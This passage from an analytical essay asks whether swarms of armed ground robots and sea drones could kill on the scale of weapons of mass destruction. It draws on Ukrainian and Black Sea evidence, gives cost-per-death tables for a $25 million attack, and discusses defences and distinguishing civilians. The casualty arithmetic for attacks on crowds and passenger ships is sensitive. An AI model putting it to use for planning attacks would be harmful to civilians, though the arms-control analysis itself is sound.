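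If Ukraine had 20,000 ground robots in use during 2026, each would have averaged about ten supply or evacuation missions in eleven months. Heavy losses could explain such a low average, but so could robots arriving late in the year or sitting in depots.

### How much the robots do by themselves

Operators steer most of Ukraine's ground robots by remote control, and StrategyPage's *Combat Robots* reports that they fire the robots' machine guns the same way.

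In late 2026, Ukrainian units began letting software do some of the driving. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a National Guard unit that mapped a route in advance and then let a robot follow it for almost 20 kilometres. Because nobody had to steer, the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* calls a mission of about the same length a world first.

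Within days, the manufacturer Tencore claimed another world first, for a 17-hour run with Ukraine's Achilles brigade. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, points out that the company had been less certain in an interview published on 11 November, when it said its first combat mission that summer was only "maybe" the world's first.

These robots drove themselves along a route but did not choose what to attack. In Kallenborn's terms, they had some self-mobility but no self-targeting, the reverse of the South Korean gun turret. The weapon carriers at Lyman were also remotely operated, so the attack used drones en masse on the ground. Such a force needs operators, so it lacks the autonomy that made Russell worry about scale.

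### Ground swarms and armed robot dogs

Major Andrew Sanders of the US Army predicted in *Drone Swarms* (2017), a monograph for the Army's staff college, that ground swarms would be the last kind to emerge, after swarms in the air and at sea. Natural and man-made obstacles get in their way, and moving over land takes more sophisticated machines. The Army did not expect fully autonomous ground vehicles until 2035, or fully autonomous swarms of them until 2050. But the Navy and Marines thought rudimentary ground swarms were already possible.

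Sanders's prediction about the order has held up so far. Israel has used an aerial swarm in combat, and the US Navy has tested a swarm of boats, but no country is known to have fought with a true swarm of armed ground robots. Kallenborn's paper for the Observer Research Foundation mentions Torch-X, a system from the Israeli company Elbit that combines ground and aerial vehicles, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA tested swarms of both in its OFFSET trials.

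Other examples are swarms in name only. Sanders relays a Russian claim that a "swarm" of armed robots guarded missile bases, but people controlled those robots remotely. Rebels in Libya in 2011 mounted machine guns on remote-controlled toys, and fighters in Syria used similar vehicles, including a small remote-controlled tank. As of 2017, there was no evidence that any non-state group had used such machines in groups.

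Four-legged robots can climb stairs and step over rubble. The American company Ghost Robotics displayed one with a rifle on its back at an army trade show in 2021. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a remotely operated, rifle-carrying robot dog leading soldiers into a mock building during an exercise with Cambodia. At the Zhuhai air show that November, a Chinese state arms company presented larger "robot wolves" as a pack, with different machines for scouting, attacking and carrying supplies. China paraded the wolves through Beijing in September 2025.

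A pack that divided up those roles by itself would be a swarm. A parade or promotional video can't show whether the machines do that or whether operators out of sight are directing each one. It also can't show how well a robot dog shoots on rough ground, or how many would still be working after an hour of fighting. Armed legged robots exist, but there is very little public evidence about what they could do in large numbers.

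### Reaching people on the ground

Russell (2022) expected autonomous weapons to be smaller, cheaper and more agile than a tank or a soldier. Agility is the hardest of these to achieve on land. *Ground Combat Overmatch Through Control of the Atmospheric Littoral* (Dougherty, 2019) describes how robots in a 2015 DARPA contest struggled to open doors and cross uneven ground, and how a security robot fell into an office park's fountain in 2017. A city at war is much harder to cross, with barricades, craters, debris and wrecked vehicles everywhere, and better software wouldn't remove these obstacles. Dougherty describes the way ten metres up, by contrast, as "nearly as smooth as the floor of a laboratory".

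Dougherty, a US Air Force colonel, was arguing for low-flying combat drones and had reason to stress the weaknesses of competing weapons. Robots have also improved a great deal since 2015. But the basic difficulty remains. In November 2026 a news photographer found Ukrainian soldiers helping a ground robot that had driven onto sand beside a road.

An attack on civilians might also begin in a city that is much easier for ground robots to cross than Dougherty's ruined one. A city untouched by fighting has paved streets and wheelchair ramps, and in some cities robotaxis already drive through ordinary traffic. Ground robots might therefore reach people in the street quite easily, but reaching them indoors would be harder. Stairs stop most wheeled robots, and a shut door stops almost all small ground robots. A shut door stops a quadcopter too, but a flying robot has more ways into a building.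 According to Choussat, drones have been able to map interiors and find people in them since at least 2022.

Speed affects how many people get indoors in time. The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone about the size of a dinner plate, can fly at 90 miles per hour, according to Russell. Small tracked robots mostly move at speeds between a walk and a run. Anyone who sees one coming may have time to go upstairs, and news of the attack would travel much faster than the robots.

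Ground robots are also harder to control by radio than aircraft, because hills and buildings block signals near the ground, while an aircraft usually has a clearer line to its operator. Relay aircraft or satellite links can help, at extra cost. Autonomy would solve the problem for a robot that hunts alone, but the robots in a true swarm have to communicate with each other, and walls would often block their signals.

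Ground robots do have an advantage in energy and firepower. A hovering aircraft uses power constantly, while a parked robot uses almost none. Choussat says that an FPV drone with an explosive usually flies for only about 15 minutes, but RUSI says hybrid ground robots can run for scores of hours. A ground robot can also carry far more. The *Uncrewed Ground Systems Primer* (2023) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that leaving out the crew frees up space for other equipment. An explosive drone destroys itself when it attacks, but a robot with a machine gun can keep firing until it runs out of ammunition or someone stops it, so its "deaths per vehicle" could be well above one.

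### Defences on land

In Ukraine, nets now cover roads and parts of cities to catch small drones. These nets do not stop ground robots, because soldiers hang them high enough for vehicles to drive underneath. Even if they hung lower, a mesh that stops an aircraft weighing a kilogram or two would not hold a vehicle weighing several hundred.

But cities already have many obstacles that limit where a ground robot can go, such as walls, kerbs, steps, ditches, rivers and security bollards, most of which are there for other reasons. Choussat's best argument about aerial attacks was that a city would have to install defences everywhere in advance. On land, some of those defences already exist. They are patchy and would do little to protect a crowd on an open street, but they make it unlikely that robots could cover a whole city as aircraft might.

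Armies also have many weapons that can destroy ground robots. Anti-tank weapons are built to defeat vehicles with much thicker armour, and machine guns can disable many of the lighter machines. In Ukraine, small attack drones are a constant danger to anything that drives near the front. Ground robots occasionally defeat these drones. Ukraine's defence ministry posted a video in October 2026 in which a ground robot drifted into an approaching Russian drone and knocked it out of the air.

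Cost also favours the defender on the ground, unlike in the air, because a $500 drone can destroy a robot worth many times as much. But this advantage only matters once defenders arrive, so an attack without warning could still kill many people in its first minutes. In a long attack, ground robots would probably fare badly unless the attacker also controlled the air.

### What $25 million would buy

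In the aerial example, $25 million worth of $500 drones killed 12,500 people, one for each drone that arrived. The same calculation for ground robots requires a price, and reliable public prices for armed models are scarce. The Associated Press reported in July 2024 that the Odyssey, a Ukrainian robot that resembles a small tank, cost $35,000, about a tenth of the price of an imported model. It was a rescue and supply prototype that its makers could adapt to carry a machine gun, and an armed version would presumably cost more.

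At $35,000 each, the attacker could buy 714 robots. Nobody has published a good loss rate for ground robots, so the simplest choice is to keep the assumption for aerial swarms that a quarter arrive. About 179 robots would then reach the target, and each would have to kill about 70 people for the swarm to kill 12,500.

If the same share of vehicles arrives in both cases, a ground robot matches $500 drones when it kills one person for every $500 it costs. To match drones at $3,300, the average that Ukraine's 2026 budget implies, it has to kill one person for every $3,300.

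| Vehicle | Price | Vehicles for $25 million | Arrivals (a quarter) | Deaths per arrival to match $500 drones (12,500 deaths) | Deaths per arrival to match $3,300 drones (1,900 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small four-legged robot, unarmed | $1,600 | 15,625 | about 3,900 | about 3 | about 0.5 |
| Odyssey | $35,000 | 714 | about 179 | 70 | about 11 |
| Imported equivalent | $350,000 | 71 | about 18 | 700 | about 106 |

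The four-legged robot is the Go2, a civilian product that the Chinese company Unitree launched in 2023 at a starting price of about $1,600. That price doesn't include a weapon or the software to use one.

Nothing in the Ukrainian evidence comes close to 70 deaths per robot. For comparison, a man who drove a lorry into a holiday crowd in Nice in 2016 killed 86 people, in one of the deadliest vehicle attacks on record. The robots would have to kill nearly that many people 179 times over in the same attack, even though the crowds would scatter as soon as it began. Even if every robot arrived, each would have to kill 17 or 18 people.

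Eleven deaths per arriving robot is less far-fetched. Individual gunmen have killed more than that, and a robot with a machine gun might do so in a crowd. But it would be much harder for all the arriving robots to average eleven deaths than for one robot to cause that many, because later robots would find fewer people outside.

The aerial example also had a much lower estimate of about 400 deaths, based on $3,300 drones and the kill rate of Ukrainian pilots. To match it, a ground attacker would have to kill slightly more than one person for every two Odyssey-priced robots bought. That is plausible, but the two kinds of attack are equally deadly in this comparison only because it assumes that the aerial one mostly fails.

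High prices also undermine one of Russell's replies to doubts about reliability. Russell argues that an autonomous weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for a military, because it can send three weapons instead of one. Sending three is much harder at $35,000 each than at $500. Weight also makes a swarm harder to transport, and Kallenborn notes that even a swarm of 10,000 drones has to get to the battlefield before it can do anything. The Odyssey weighs about 800 kilograms, so 714 of them would weigh more than 550 tonnes. Russell's speculative shipping container, by contrast, holds a million tiny aircraft.

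### How the gap could narrow

The strongest objection to these results is that they are based on today's ground robots, used in a role that suits aircraft. Ground robots could become more dangerous if they carried heavier weapons, attacked for longer, cost less or were smaller.

Heavy weapons could raise the number of deaths per vehicle. A truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, more than twice as many as an Odyssey would need to kill, and Ukraine's converted personnel carrier shows that an army can send a large explosive vehicle forward without a driver. An attacker would then no longer need people willing to die, or even to be near the target. So a modest number of large vehicles could, in principle, kill as many people as thousands of small aircraft.

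This is a real danger, but it has little to do with swarms, because the vehicles would not have to coordinate or recognise people. Governments already try to keep vehicle bombs away from crowds and buildings. Large vehicles are also harder to stockpile secretly, as are Russell's robotic tanks.

A longer attack would make better use of ground robots' endurance. The $25 million example leaves out time, which could matter a great deal in a siege. But Dougherty expects combat drones to also land, save power and guard a place for long periods, and Choussat thinks that small ones could lie in wait for days or weeks. Ground robots' advantage is therefore smaller than a comparison of flight time with driving time suggests. It is greatest where the robot also has to carry a heavy weapon.

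Ground robots will probably get cheaper, since large orders and competition among manufacturers tend to lower prices. Ukraine's use of them more than quadrupled in 2026, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers’ Lives* describes contests among designs for supply, evacuation and combat. But if each arriving robot killed five people, its price would have to fall to $2,500, 93% less than the Odyssey's, to match the $500 drones, and drones may get cheaper too.

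Small legged robots are the most serious possibility. They can climb stairs, and factories already make them for the civilian market. At the Go2's price, each robot that reached its target would need to kill only about three people to match the $500 drones per dollar, and fewer than one on average to match the $3,300 drones. A working weapon would cost more than the base robot, but the $500 drone would also cost more if it had to fly without its usual human pilot. Unitree, which makes the Go2, was one of six robotics companies that promised in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, but that promise doesn't bind a government that buys or copies them.

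An armed robot dog would still be slower than a drone, and a closed door could stop it. It would also lose much of the firepower and endurance that make ground robots formidable, because heavy weapons, plenty of ammunition and days of operation require a large vehicle. A ground robot has to be small to be cheap and get into buildings, and a legged robot as cheap as a quadcopter would have little room for weapons or batteries.

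## Could sea drone swarms kill on the same scale?

Sea drones largely avoid the trade-off that limits ground robots. Water supports heavy loads, so a sea drone can carry hundreds of kilograms of explosives for hundreds of kilometres, and the open sea has no obstacles like stairs or doors. Sea drones have also had far more success in war than armed ground robots. But they have mostly succeeded in damaging and sinking ships, and the number of ships lost is a poor guide to the number of people killed.

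### Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea

Ukraine had almost no navy when Russia invaded in February 2022, and it scuttled its own flagship to keep the Russians from capturing it. Its intelligence services then took the lead in developing explosive boats that an operator steers into a target. The Snake Island Institute, a research organisation that worked with the Ukrainian units involved, describes two main types. The Magura V5, from military intelligence, has a range of up to 800 kilometres and costs about $273,000. The larger Sea Baby, from the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), can travel at least 1,000 kilometres and costs $220,000 to $250,000.

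The early missions mostly failed. In one of the first, five prototypes lost their satellite link on the way to the target and only two came back. In May 2023 three Maguras attacked the Russian reconnaissance ship *Ivan Khurs*. The Russians destroyed two of them, and the third exploded without doing critical damage. Ukraine then sent larger groups, typically six to ten boats, and in early 2024 it sank three ships in about five weeks:

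- the missile corvette *Ivanovets*, worth $60–70 million, with six boats that cost about $1.64 million in total
- the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov*, with ten boats, of which the Russians destroyed the first four
- the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*, with five boats, after two earlier attacks had only damaged it

The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says that sea drones have destroyed or critically damaged more than 25 Russian military vessels. An earlier count by Ukrainian military intelligence, reported in Charter97's *Defence Intelligence Of Ukraine*, credited the Magura V5 with hitting 18 ships in a year and a half and destroying nine of them. Both counts are Ukrainian claims, but Russia's decision to move its major ships from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, farther from Ukraine, supports the general picture. Other weapons also contributed to Russia's losses. The Ministry of Defence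 of Ukraine notes that missiles sank the Black Sea Fleet's flagship, the cruiser *Moskva*.

The campaign has continued and spread. *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* (Zoria, 2026) reports that a newer Ukrainian boat, the Sargan 3000, sank the *Izumrud* in July 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Beyond the Black Sea* reports strikes on five vessels linked to the Russian military in 12 days, from the Baltic to the Mediterranean.

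Figures for deaths are much scarcer than for ships. Ukrainian military intelligence reported seven sailors killed and six wounded on the *Sergei Kotov*, and thought that Russia had probably evacuated the other 52 (cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 5, 2024*). That is a low toll for the loss of a $65 million ship. The toll on the *Ivanovets* may have been much higher. The Snake Island Institute writes that the crew had almost no chance of surviving once the ship's own missiles exploded, but it doesn't give the number of deaths. Corvettes of that class normally carry about 40 people.

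The groups of six to ten boats were drones en masse, although the institute calls them "swarms". It describes a control station with a chair, a yoke, a throttle and goggles that show the view from the boat's cameras. If every boat needs its own operator, Russell's argument from scale doesn't apply to them, just as it doesn't apply to the robots at Lyman.

### Deaths aboard merchant ships

The Houthis, a Yemeni militia aligned with Iran, attacked more than 130 merchant ships after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, according to S&P Global. They used missiles, aircraft and sea drones. Altogether, these attacks had killed eight seafarers by July 2025, according to Marine Link (2025). One of them died in June 2024 on the *Tutor*, which sank after a bomb-carrying drone boat hit it, according to ABC News' *Ship attacked by Yemen's Houthi rebels in fatal assault sinks*.

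Half of the eight deaths come from the attack on the *Eternity C* in July 2025, and reports of how many died in it conflict. Marine Link reported four dead and The Jerusalem Post two. The ship's manager, quoted in Riviera, presumed one of the 25 people aboard dead and could not account for 14 others. The Houthis said they had picked up some of the crew. Even if all 14 had died, the toll for the whole campaign would have been about 19. The day before the *Eternity C* attack, the Houthis attacked the *Magic Seas* with four sea drones, missiles and gunfire from eight small boats. A passing ship picked up all 22 people aboard.

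Sea drones reached the Persian Gulf region during the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States. Bryan-Low (2026) reported for Reuters that one hit the tanker *MKD Vyom* off Oman on 1 March and killed a crew member. Ten days later, drone boats attacked two tankers in Iraqi waters. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, lists one engineer killed on the *Safesea Vishnu* and 50 survivors.

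The Black Sea has had many more attacks. Meduza's *Russia's war against Ukraine has turned the Black Sea…* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, counts more than 570 ships attacked and at least 40 sailors killed between January and late October 2026. Cook's *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO's doorstep, official says* (2026) cites a NATO official who gave a lower figure of 442 ships, but also 40 deaths. *Gra w statki* (2026), from the Polish think tank OSW, counts 420 to 460 civilian vessels hit between July and mid-November alone, nearly four times as many as in the first half of the year. That implies at least 525 for the year to mid-November, which is closer to the higher estimate. The three sources probably use different definitions of an attack. None of them separates sea drones from aerial drones and missiles, so sea drones could have killed far fewer than 40 people.

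If each of the 570 ships had 22 people aboard, like the *Magic Seas*, about 12,500 people came under attack, the same number as died in the example of $25 million spent on $500 aerial drones. On that assumption, about one in 300 of the people aboard the ships died. Many attacks presumably did only minor damage, and some ships had hardly anyone near the point of impact. Crews can also survive when their ship sinks. Three sea drones sank the container ship *Contship Jet* off Bulgaria on 28 October, and all 18 crew members lived.

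### Naval swarm trials

The US Navy has been testing boat swarms for longer than most armies have been testing swarms of any kind. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) describes a 2014 trial on the James River in Virginia, in which several inflatable boats moved in step, escorted naval vessels and headed off mock enemies. They were at best a simple swarm, because the Navy added the ability to divide up tasks only later.

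In the second trial, on Chesapeake Bay in the autumn of 2016, the boats did divide up the work. Defense Daily reports that four boats shared a common picture of the area. When an unknown vessel appeared, they worked out among themselves which boat should approach it. That boat classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious and called on others to help follow it, while the rest kept patrolling. A human supervisor received updates but did not steer. This was a true swarm by Kallenborn's definition. It is less clear whether it would satisfy Bates and Quick, because the Navy doesn't say in its account what the boats would have done if they had lost contact with the supervisor.

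A trial in August 2025 may have met the stricter standard too, though the only public account is a press release from the company that sells the software. According to that release, Scientific Systems' *Advanced Software Enables Coordinated, Autonomous Execution of Complex Maritime Operations* (2025), nine boats searched for, monitored and engaged targets together without a lead vessel. One remote operator set the rules and the aim, and the boats could carry on if communications failed. Bates and Quick could not have counted the trial because the company did not announce it until November.

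Other recent cases are harder to classify:

- The US Navy ran eight small boats "with minimal human input", as Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* reports. That describes their autonomy but not whether they adjusted to one another.
- In June 2026 American soldiers in the Philippines sent out what Warren (2026), in *Salaknib 2026*, calls a swarm, to watch over a transport ship's route. The boats steered themselves and reported what they detected, but Warren doesn't mention any division of labour or how many boats there were.
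- The head of the American company HavocAI said that its "100 or so" boats had shown they could work together, according to Seapower. If all of them did so at once, it would be by far the largest naval swarm on record, but the remark could equally describe many small tests.
- In late 2025 aerial and surface drones sank a retired American frigate, the USS *Simpson*. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) has the word "swarm" in its title but says that command centres on shore coordinated the attack, which points to drones en masse.

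Sea drone software is not yet dependable. During a US Navy test off California in 2025, one autonomous boat stalled and another ran into it. Weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat towing it and thrown the captain into the water. StratNews Global, which carried the Reuters report, attributes both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error.

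Even so, a sea swarm would have far fewer vehicles to coordinate than an aerial swarm bought with the same budget. At today's prices, $25 million buys about 90 sea drones, only ten times as many as in the 2025 trial. A navy could plausibly run a swarm of that size within a few years. It is harder to estimate how many people the swarm could reach.

### Underwater drones

In December 2025 the SBU said it had disabled a Russian submarine at its berth in Novorossiysk with an underwater drone called the Sub Sea Baby. Plunkett and Barton (2025) write in *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine* that the SBU published images of the explosion. Russia denied any damage, according to Marine Technology News' *Ukraine Says Underwater Drones Hit Submarine, Russia Denies Damage* (2025). The strike is evidence that underwater drones can get into a naval base, but because the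 damage is disputed, it isn't evidence of how much harm they do there. It also doesn't appear to have involved a swarm.

A true underwater swarm is much harder to build than a surface one because its members can barely communicate with each other. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a few metres, so drones can't use satellite links or satellite navigation while submerged. Light can carry a lot of data underwater, but usually only for tens of metres. Sound travels farther, and an acoustic modem can send a message several kilometres, but at perhaps a few thousand bits per second, compared with hundreds of millions for a household wireless network.

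Sound also travels slowly, at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so a message takes almost seven seconds to cover ten kilometres, and a reply takes just as long. Vehicles that share one channel also have to take turns. If each of 100 underwater drones needed half a second to report its position, one round of reports would take 50 seconds plus the sound's travel time, and by then the first positions would be out of date. Drones in the air or on the surface can exchange positions many times a second.

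Engineers can reduce the problem by having the vehicles exchange less information, or by pairing them with surface boats that have radio. Army Recognition describes a 2026 demonstration in which three HavocAI surface boats worked with underwater drones, though some of the vehicles were simulated. Underwater drones can also operate as drones en masse, following a plan fixed in advance, which would be enough to attack a stationary target.

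Poor communication makes underwater drones less likely to form swarms but more likely to be fully autonomous, since a person on shore can't approve a target for a vehicle that can't receive the message. Drones in an underwater attack could therefore choose their own targets, which is what worries Kallenborn, without coordinating much with each other.

An underwater drone can reach few people, though. It can attack ships, submarines and structures that stand in the water, but not people on land, even on a beach.

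### The $25 million example at sea

The Snake Island Institute puts the price of a Magura V5 at $273,000, so $25 million would buy 91 of them. (The Georgetown Security Studies Review estimates $250,000 to $300,000 each, which would give between 83 and 100.) If a quarter arrived, as in the examples for aircraft and ground robots, about 23 boats would have to kill 12,500 people, or around 550 each, to match the $500 drones. Even to match the $3,300 drones, which killed 1,900, each boat would have to kill more than 80 people.

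An arrival rate of one quarter may be too low for sea drones. Up to six of ten boats got through in the attack that sank the *Tsezar Kunikov*, and Ukraine's security council puts the "combat effectiveness" of sea drones at nearly 90%, though it doesn't define the term. Even if all 91 boats arrived, each would have to kill about 137 people to match the $500 drones.

The second limit is the number of people aboard, which better weapons can't change. However powerful the explosion, an attack on a ship with 18 people can't kill more than 18 unless others are close by. For each of three real attacks, the table estimates what would happen if an attacker repeated it until all 91 boats were gone. The calculation assumes that every attack succeeds, as these did, and leaves out the boats lost in the two earlier attempts on the *Sergei Kotov*.

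| Attack | Boats used | People aboard | Deaths from 91 boats if everyone aboard died | Deaths from 91 boats at the reported toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sergei Kotov*, patrol ship | 5 | 65 | about 1,180 | about 130 |
| *Ivanovets*, corvette | 6 | about 40 | about 610 | no figure published |
| *Contship Jet*, container ship | 3 | 18 | about 550 | 0 |

The highest result for sea drones is a little over 60% of the toll from the $3,300 drones and less than a tenth of the toll from the $500 drones, and it assumes about 18 sinkings with no survivors. If each sinking killed as many people as Ukraine reported for the *Sergei Kotov*, $25 million spent on sea drones would kill fewer people than the lowest estimate for aircraft, about 400. If the *Ivanovets* really lost its whole crew, the same money spent on attacks like that one could kill somewhat more people than that estimate.

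Cheaper boats are unlikely to match aerial drones on cost per death. In the attack on the *Sergei Kotov* there were 1.4 deaths per boat. The $500 aerial drones cost $2,000 per death once losses are included, so to match them each boat would have to cost $2,800, about 1% of the present price. Few jet skis are that cheap, even without long-range navigation, a satellite link or explosives.

Sea drones are a very cost-effective way to destroy expensive ships, but most ships carry very few people. The drones that sank the *Ivanovets* destroyed a ship worth nearly 40 times as much as they cost. About two million people work on the world's merchant ships, fewer than live in a single large city, and they are spread over every ocean and not all aboard at once.

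This is why Russell's argument from scale is much weaker at sea. A thousand times as many sea drones would need a thousand times as many ships with people on them to attack, but in a war owners keep ships in port or send them elsewhere, as the Russian navy did when it left Sevastopol. Keeping ships away can still hurt people, for instance through a blockade, but it leaves fewer people within reach of the drones.

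Endurance doesn't change the result much. A sea drone with a range of 1,000 kilometres can threaten a larger area than a small quadcopter, and one that drifts with its engine off could wait for days. But waiting adds to the deaths only if people keep coming within reach, and ships can often change course.

### Harbour and ship defences

Navies defend ships and harbours against sea drones with floating barriers and nets, guns, patrol boats, aircraft and jamming. These defences have worked poorly so far. The Snake Island Institute judges Russia's improvised barriers and small-arms fire inadequate, although crews destroyed two of the three boats that attacked the *Ivan Khurs*. Sea drones are fast, and Cook reports that radar has trouble detecting them because they sit low in the water.

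Russian helicopters had some success hunting the boats by day. Ukraine responded by fitting some boats with anti-aircraft missiles. One shot down a helicopter on 31 December 2024, and by May 2025 Ukraine claimed to have shot down two fighter jets the same way. Warships at sea with more practice and more purpose-built weapons might do better than the Russian fleet has. At a Baltic exercise in June 2026, an American unit used its uncrewed boats to train allied navies against this kind of attack, according to *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026* (Keenan, 2026).

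The newest defence is another sea drone. On 12 September 2026, a Ukrainian Sargan 3000 sank a Russian drone boat. *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (Sutton, 2026) calls this the first fight of its kind. By mid-November, the Ukrainian navy had reported a second victory for the same type of boat. Two wins are too few to judge by, but they suggest that uncrewed boats costing about as much as the attackers could one day guard harbours.

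The people on a ship are easier to save than the ship itself. A French patrol aircraft spotted the drones heading for the *Contship Jet* about half an hour before they struck. Nobody stopped the drones, and the ship sank, but the crew had time to get off and Bulgarian navy vessels picked them up. NATO has since promised more radar, patrol aircraft and drones for the Black Sea. Half an hour's warning helps a city under aerial attack much less, because hundreds of thousands of people can't all leave in that time, and a drone can follow those who try.

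A harbour can't move the way a ship can, but it usually has few entrances, and defenders know where they are. Boats, unlike aircraft, have to use them. The reported strike on the submarine in Novorossiysk suggests that this advantage may be smaller against underwater drones, which are harder to detect.

### Coastal cities and passenger ships

All of these estimates are based on cargo ships and fairly small warships. Someone who thinks sea drones are weapons of mass destruction could reply that these are the wrong targets to consider, because many people live beside the water or travel on it in crowds.

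Sea drones can reach cities. In September 2026, Ukrainian sea drones struck the port of Sochi, a Russian resort, for the first time, according to *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi* (Altman, 2026). A large explosion on a busy waterfront could kill many people, as a truck bomb could on land. But boats have to stop at the water's edge, so people a few streets inland are out of reach, however many boats attack. A city with a long waterfront has more people at risk than one with a single harbour, but boats can't go looking for people in either city the way aircraft can.

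Sea drones can, however, carry aircraft. The Snake Island Institute describes a Ukrainian boat that can launch at least four small attack drones. At four per boat, $25 million would deliver 364 attack drones. The same money would buy 50,000 drones at $500 each without the boats, so launching from boats makes sense only against a target that small aircraft can't reach from land. A large uncrewed ship could carry many more aircraft at a lower cost for each. It would be a serious threat to a coastal city, but that threat belongs to the argument about aerial swarms.

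Passenger ships are a stronger counterexample. The largest cruise ships carry nearly 10,000 people, and crowded ferries can carry thousands. In January 1945 a Soviet submarine sank the *Wilhelm Gustloff*, a German ship full of refugees, and probably killed around 9,000 people. More than 4,000 died in 1987 when the Philippine ferry *Doña Paz* collided with a tanker. One sinking can therefore kill more people than would die in most versions of the $25 million example, and calculations based on cargo ship crews don't rule this out.

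These were extreme cases. When the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground off Italy in 2012 with more than 4,000 people aboard, 32 died, but it would be a mistake to rely on such luck. An uncrewed boat, like an uncrewed truck bomb, also removes the need for attackers willing to die, such as the al-Qaeda bombers who killed 17 sailors on the American destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000.

Sinking a passenger ship is still a poor example of what makes swarms special. One submarine sank the *Wilhelm Gustloff*, without coordinating with other vehicles or using software to pick out victims. The toll was so high because so many people were on one ship. An attacker also couldn't count on repeating such an attack hundreds of times, because ferry and cruise companies would stop sailing in the area long before that. If WMD were defined only by effect, a sea drone that sank a full ferry might qualify, but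 so would the torpedo, which navies have used since the nineteenth century. A limit on swarms would also do little about this danger, because it would not cover a boat attacking alone.

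## Can these swarms tell civilians from combatants?

The law of war allows attacks only on combatants and military objects, a rule called distinction. Part of the case for treating armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) as weapons of mass destruction is that they can't follow this rule. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn writes that they are "inherently unable to distinguish" military from civilian targets. He is more cautious in his longer study, where he expects AFADS to be indiscriminate "in the near term" and accepts that future software may do better.

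It is harder to show that robot swarms are inherently indiscriminate than that gas is. Gas harms whoever is in its path, but a robot's ability to recognise people depends on software that its makers can improve. In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Viveros Álvarez calls large swarms inherently indiscriminate on the grounds that no operator can meaningfully control thousands of robots, so failures become unpredictable and sometimes inevitable. The claim therefore involves two problems, recognising targets and supervising the machines, and both differ between land and sea.

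### People and vehicles on land

A self-targeting weapon on land has to tell a rifle from a rake, in Kallenborn's example, even when rain, snow or shadow obscures the view. The software would also have to judge what people are doing, because someone carrying a rifle may be a farmer, and guerrillas may wear nothing that marks them as fighters. A soldier in uniform is normally a lawful target but stops being one when too badly wounded to fight, and may become one again if pointing a gun.

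Recognising surrender is just as difficult. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no infantry present. Human operators watching through the cameras could see that the soldiers were giving up. A fully autonomous robot would have to recognise this by itself, and the soldiers might not know which gestures its software would classify as surrender.

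A ground robot's camera sits low, so cars, walls and other people often block its view. But a parked robot can watch the same person for hours. Robots that attack only tanks have a much easier task than robots that attack people, since civilians don't drive tanks. Trucks and pickups are harder to classify because armies and civilians use the same models.

### Guns that can move

Armies already use weapons that recognise targets badly, and they limit the danger by choosing where to put them. South Korea's SGR-A1 turret can't leave the demilitarised zone, where there are few civilians and anyone approaching is probably hostile, so distinguishing civilians from combatants depends mostly on where the army puts the turret.

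Putting the gun on wheels would remove that safeguard, as in Kallenborn's Antarctic example. With the same software, the gun could follow a target into a village or drive there by mistake.

Engineers could program a robot to stay inside a boundary, but it would need to track its position, and armies routinely jam satellite navigation. Civilians may also enter the area after the attack begins. Obstacles help to contain ground robots, but a long-range sea drone could leave a war zone and reach a busy shipping lane.

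### Warships and merchant ships

Kallenborn expects swarms to tell civilian from military targets more easily at sea. Trees and buildings don't hide ships on open water, and warships are often large and carry distinctive weapons. The legal judgment is also simpler because the target is normally a vessel rather than a person. A warship is a military object whoever is aboard, so the software doesn't have to judge what each sailor is doing.

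Weapons that use this advantage already exist. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that some long-range anti-ship missiles can select specific targets among groups of surface vessels, within limits people set beforehand. The American MK-60 sea mine released a torpedo when it detected a submarine, and submarines almost never carry civilians.

Merchant ships are harder to classify, because one that carries troops or weapons can become a lawful target without looking any different. In 1982 the British container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* took helicopters to the Falklands War, and Argentine missiles hit it, killing 12 people. Software that attacked only obvious warships would have ignored it, but broadening the rule to include such ships might lead the software to attack ordinary container ships too.

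Radio signals don't reliably distinguish civilian ships from military ones. Most large merchant ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps prevent collisions but is easy to falsify. In June 2021, false AIS signals placed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate near Sevastopol while both were in port in Odesa. Some crews switch AIS off to hide illegal trade and others to avoid attack, so a silent ship isn't necessarily hostile.

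A small sea drone also has a poor view. From one metre above the water, the horizon is less than four kilometres away, and waves can hide the lower parts of ships at much shorter distances. The advantage at sea is therefore greatest for a swarm that attacks only warships and has good information from other sources, and much smaller for one that hunts merchant ships carrying military cargo.

### Recent evidence on target recognition

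In 2012 the roboticist Noel Sharkey thought machines might manage limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within 50 years. Recognition has improved much faster than that. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, under 215 combinations of conditions. They varied its direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, and how many civilians were around and how close they were.

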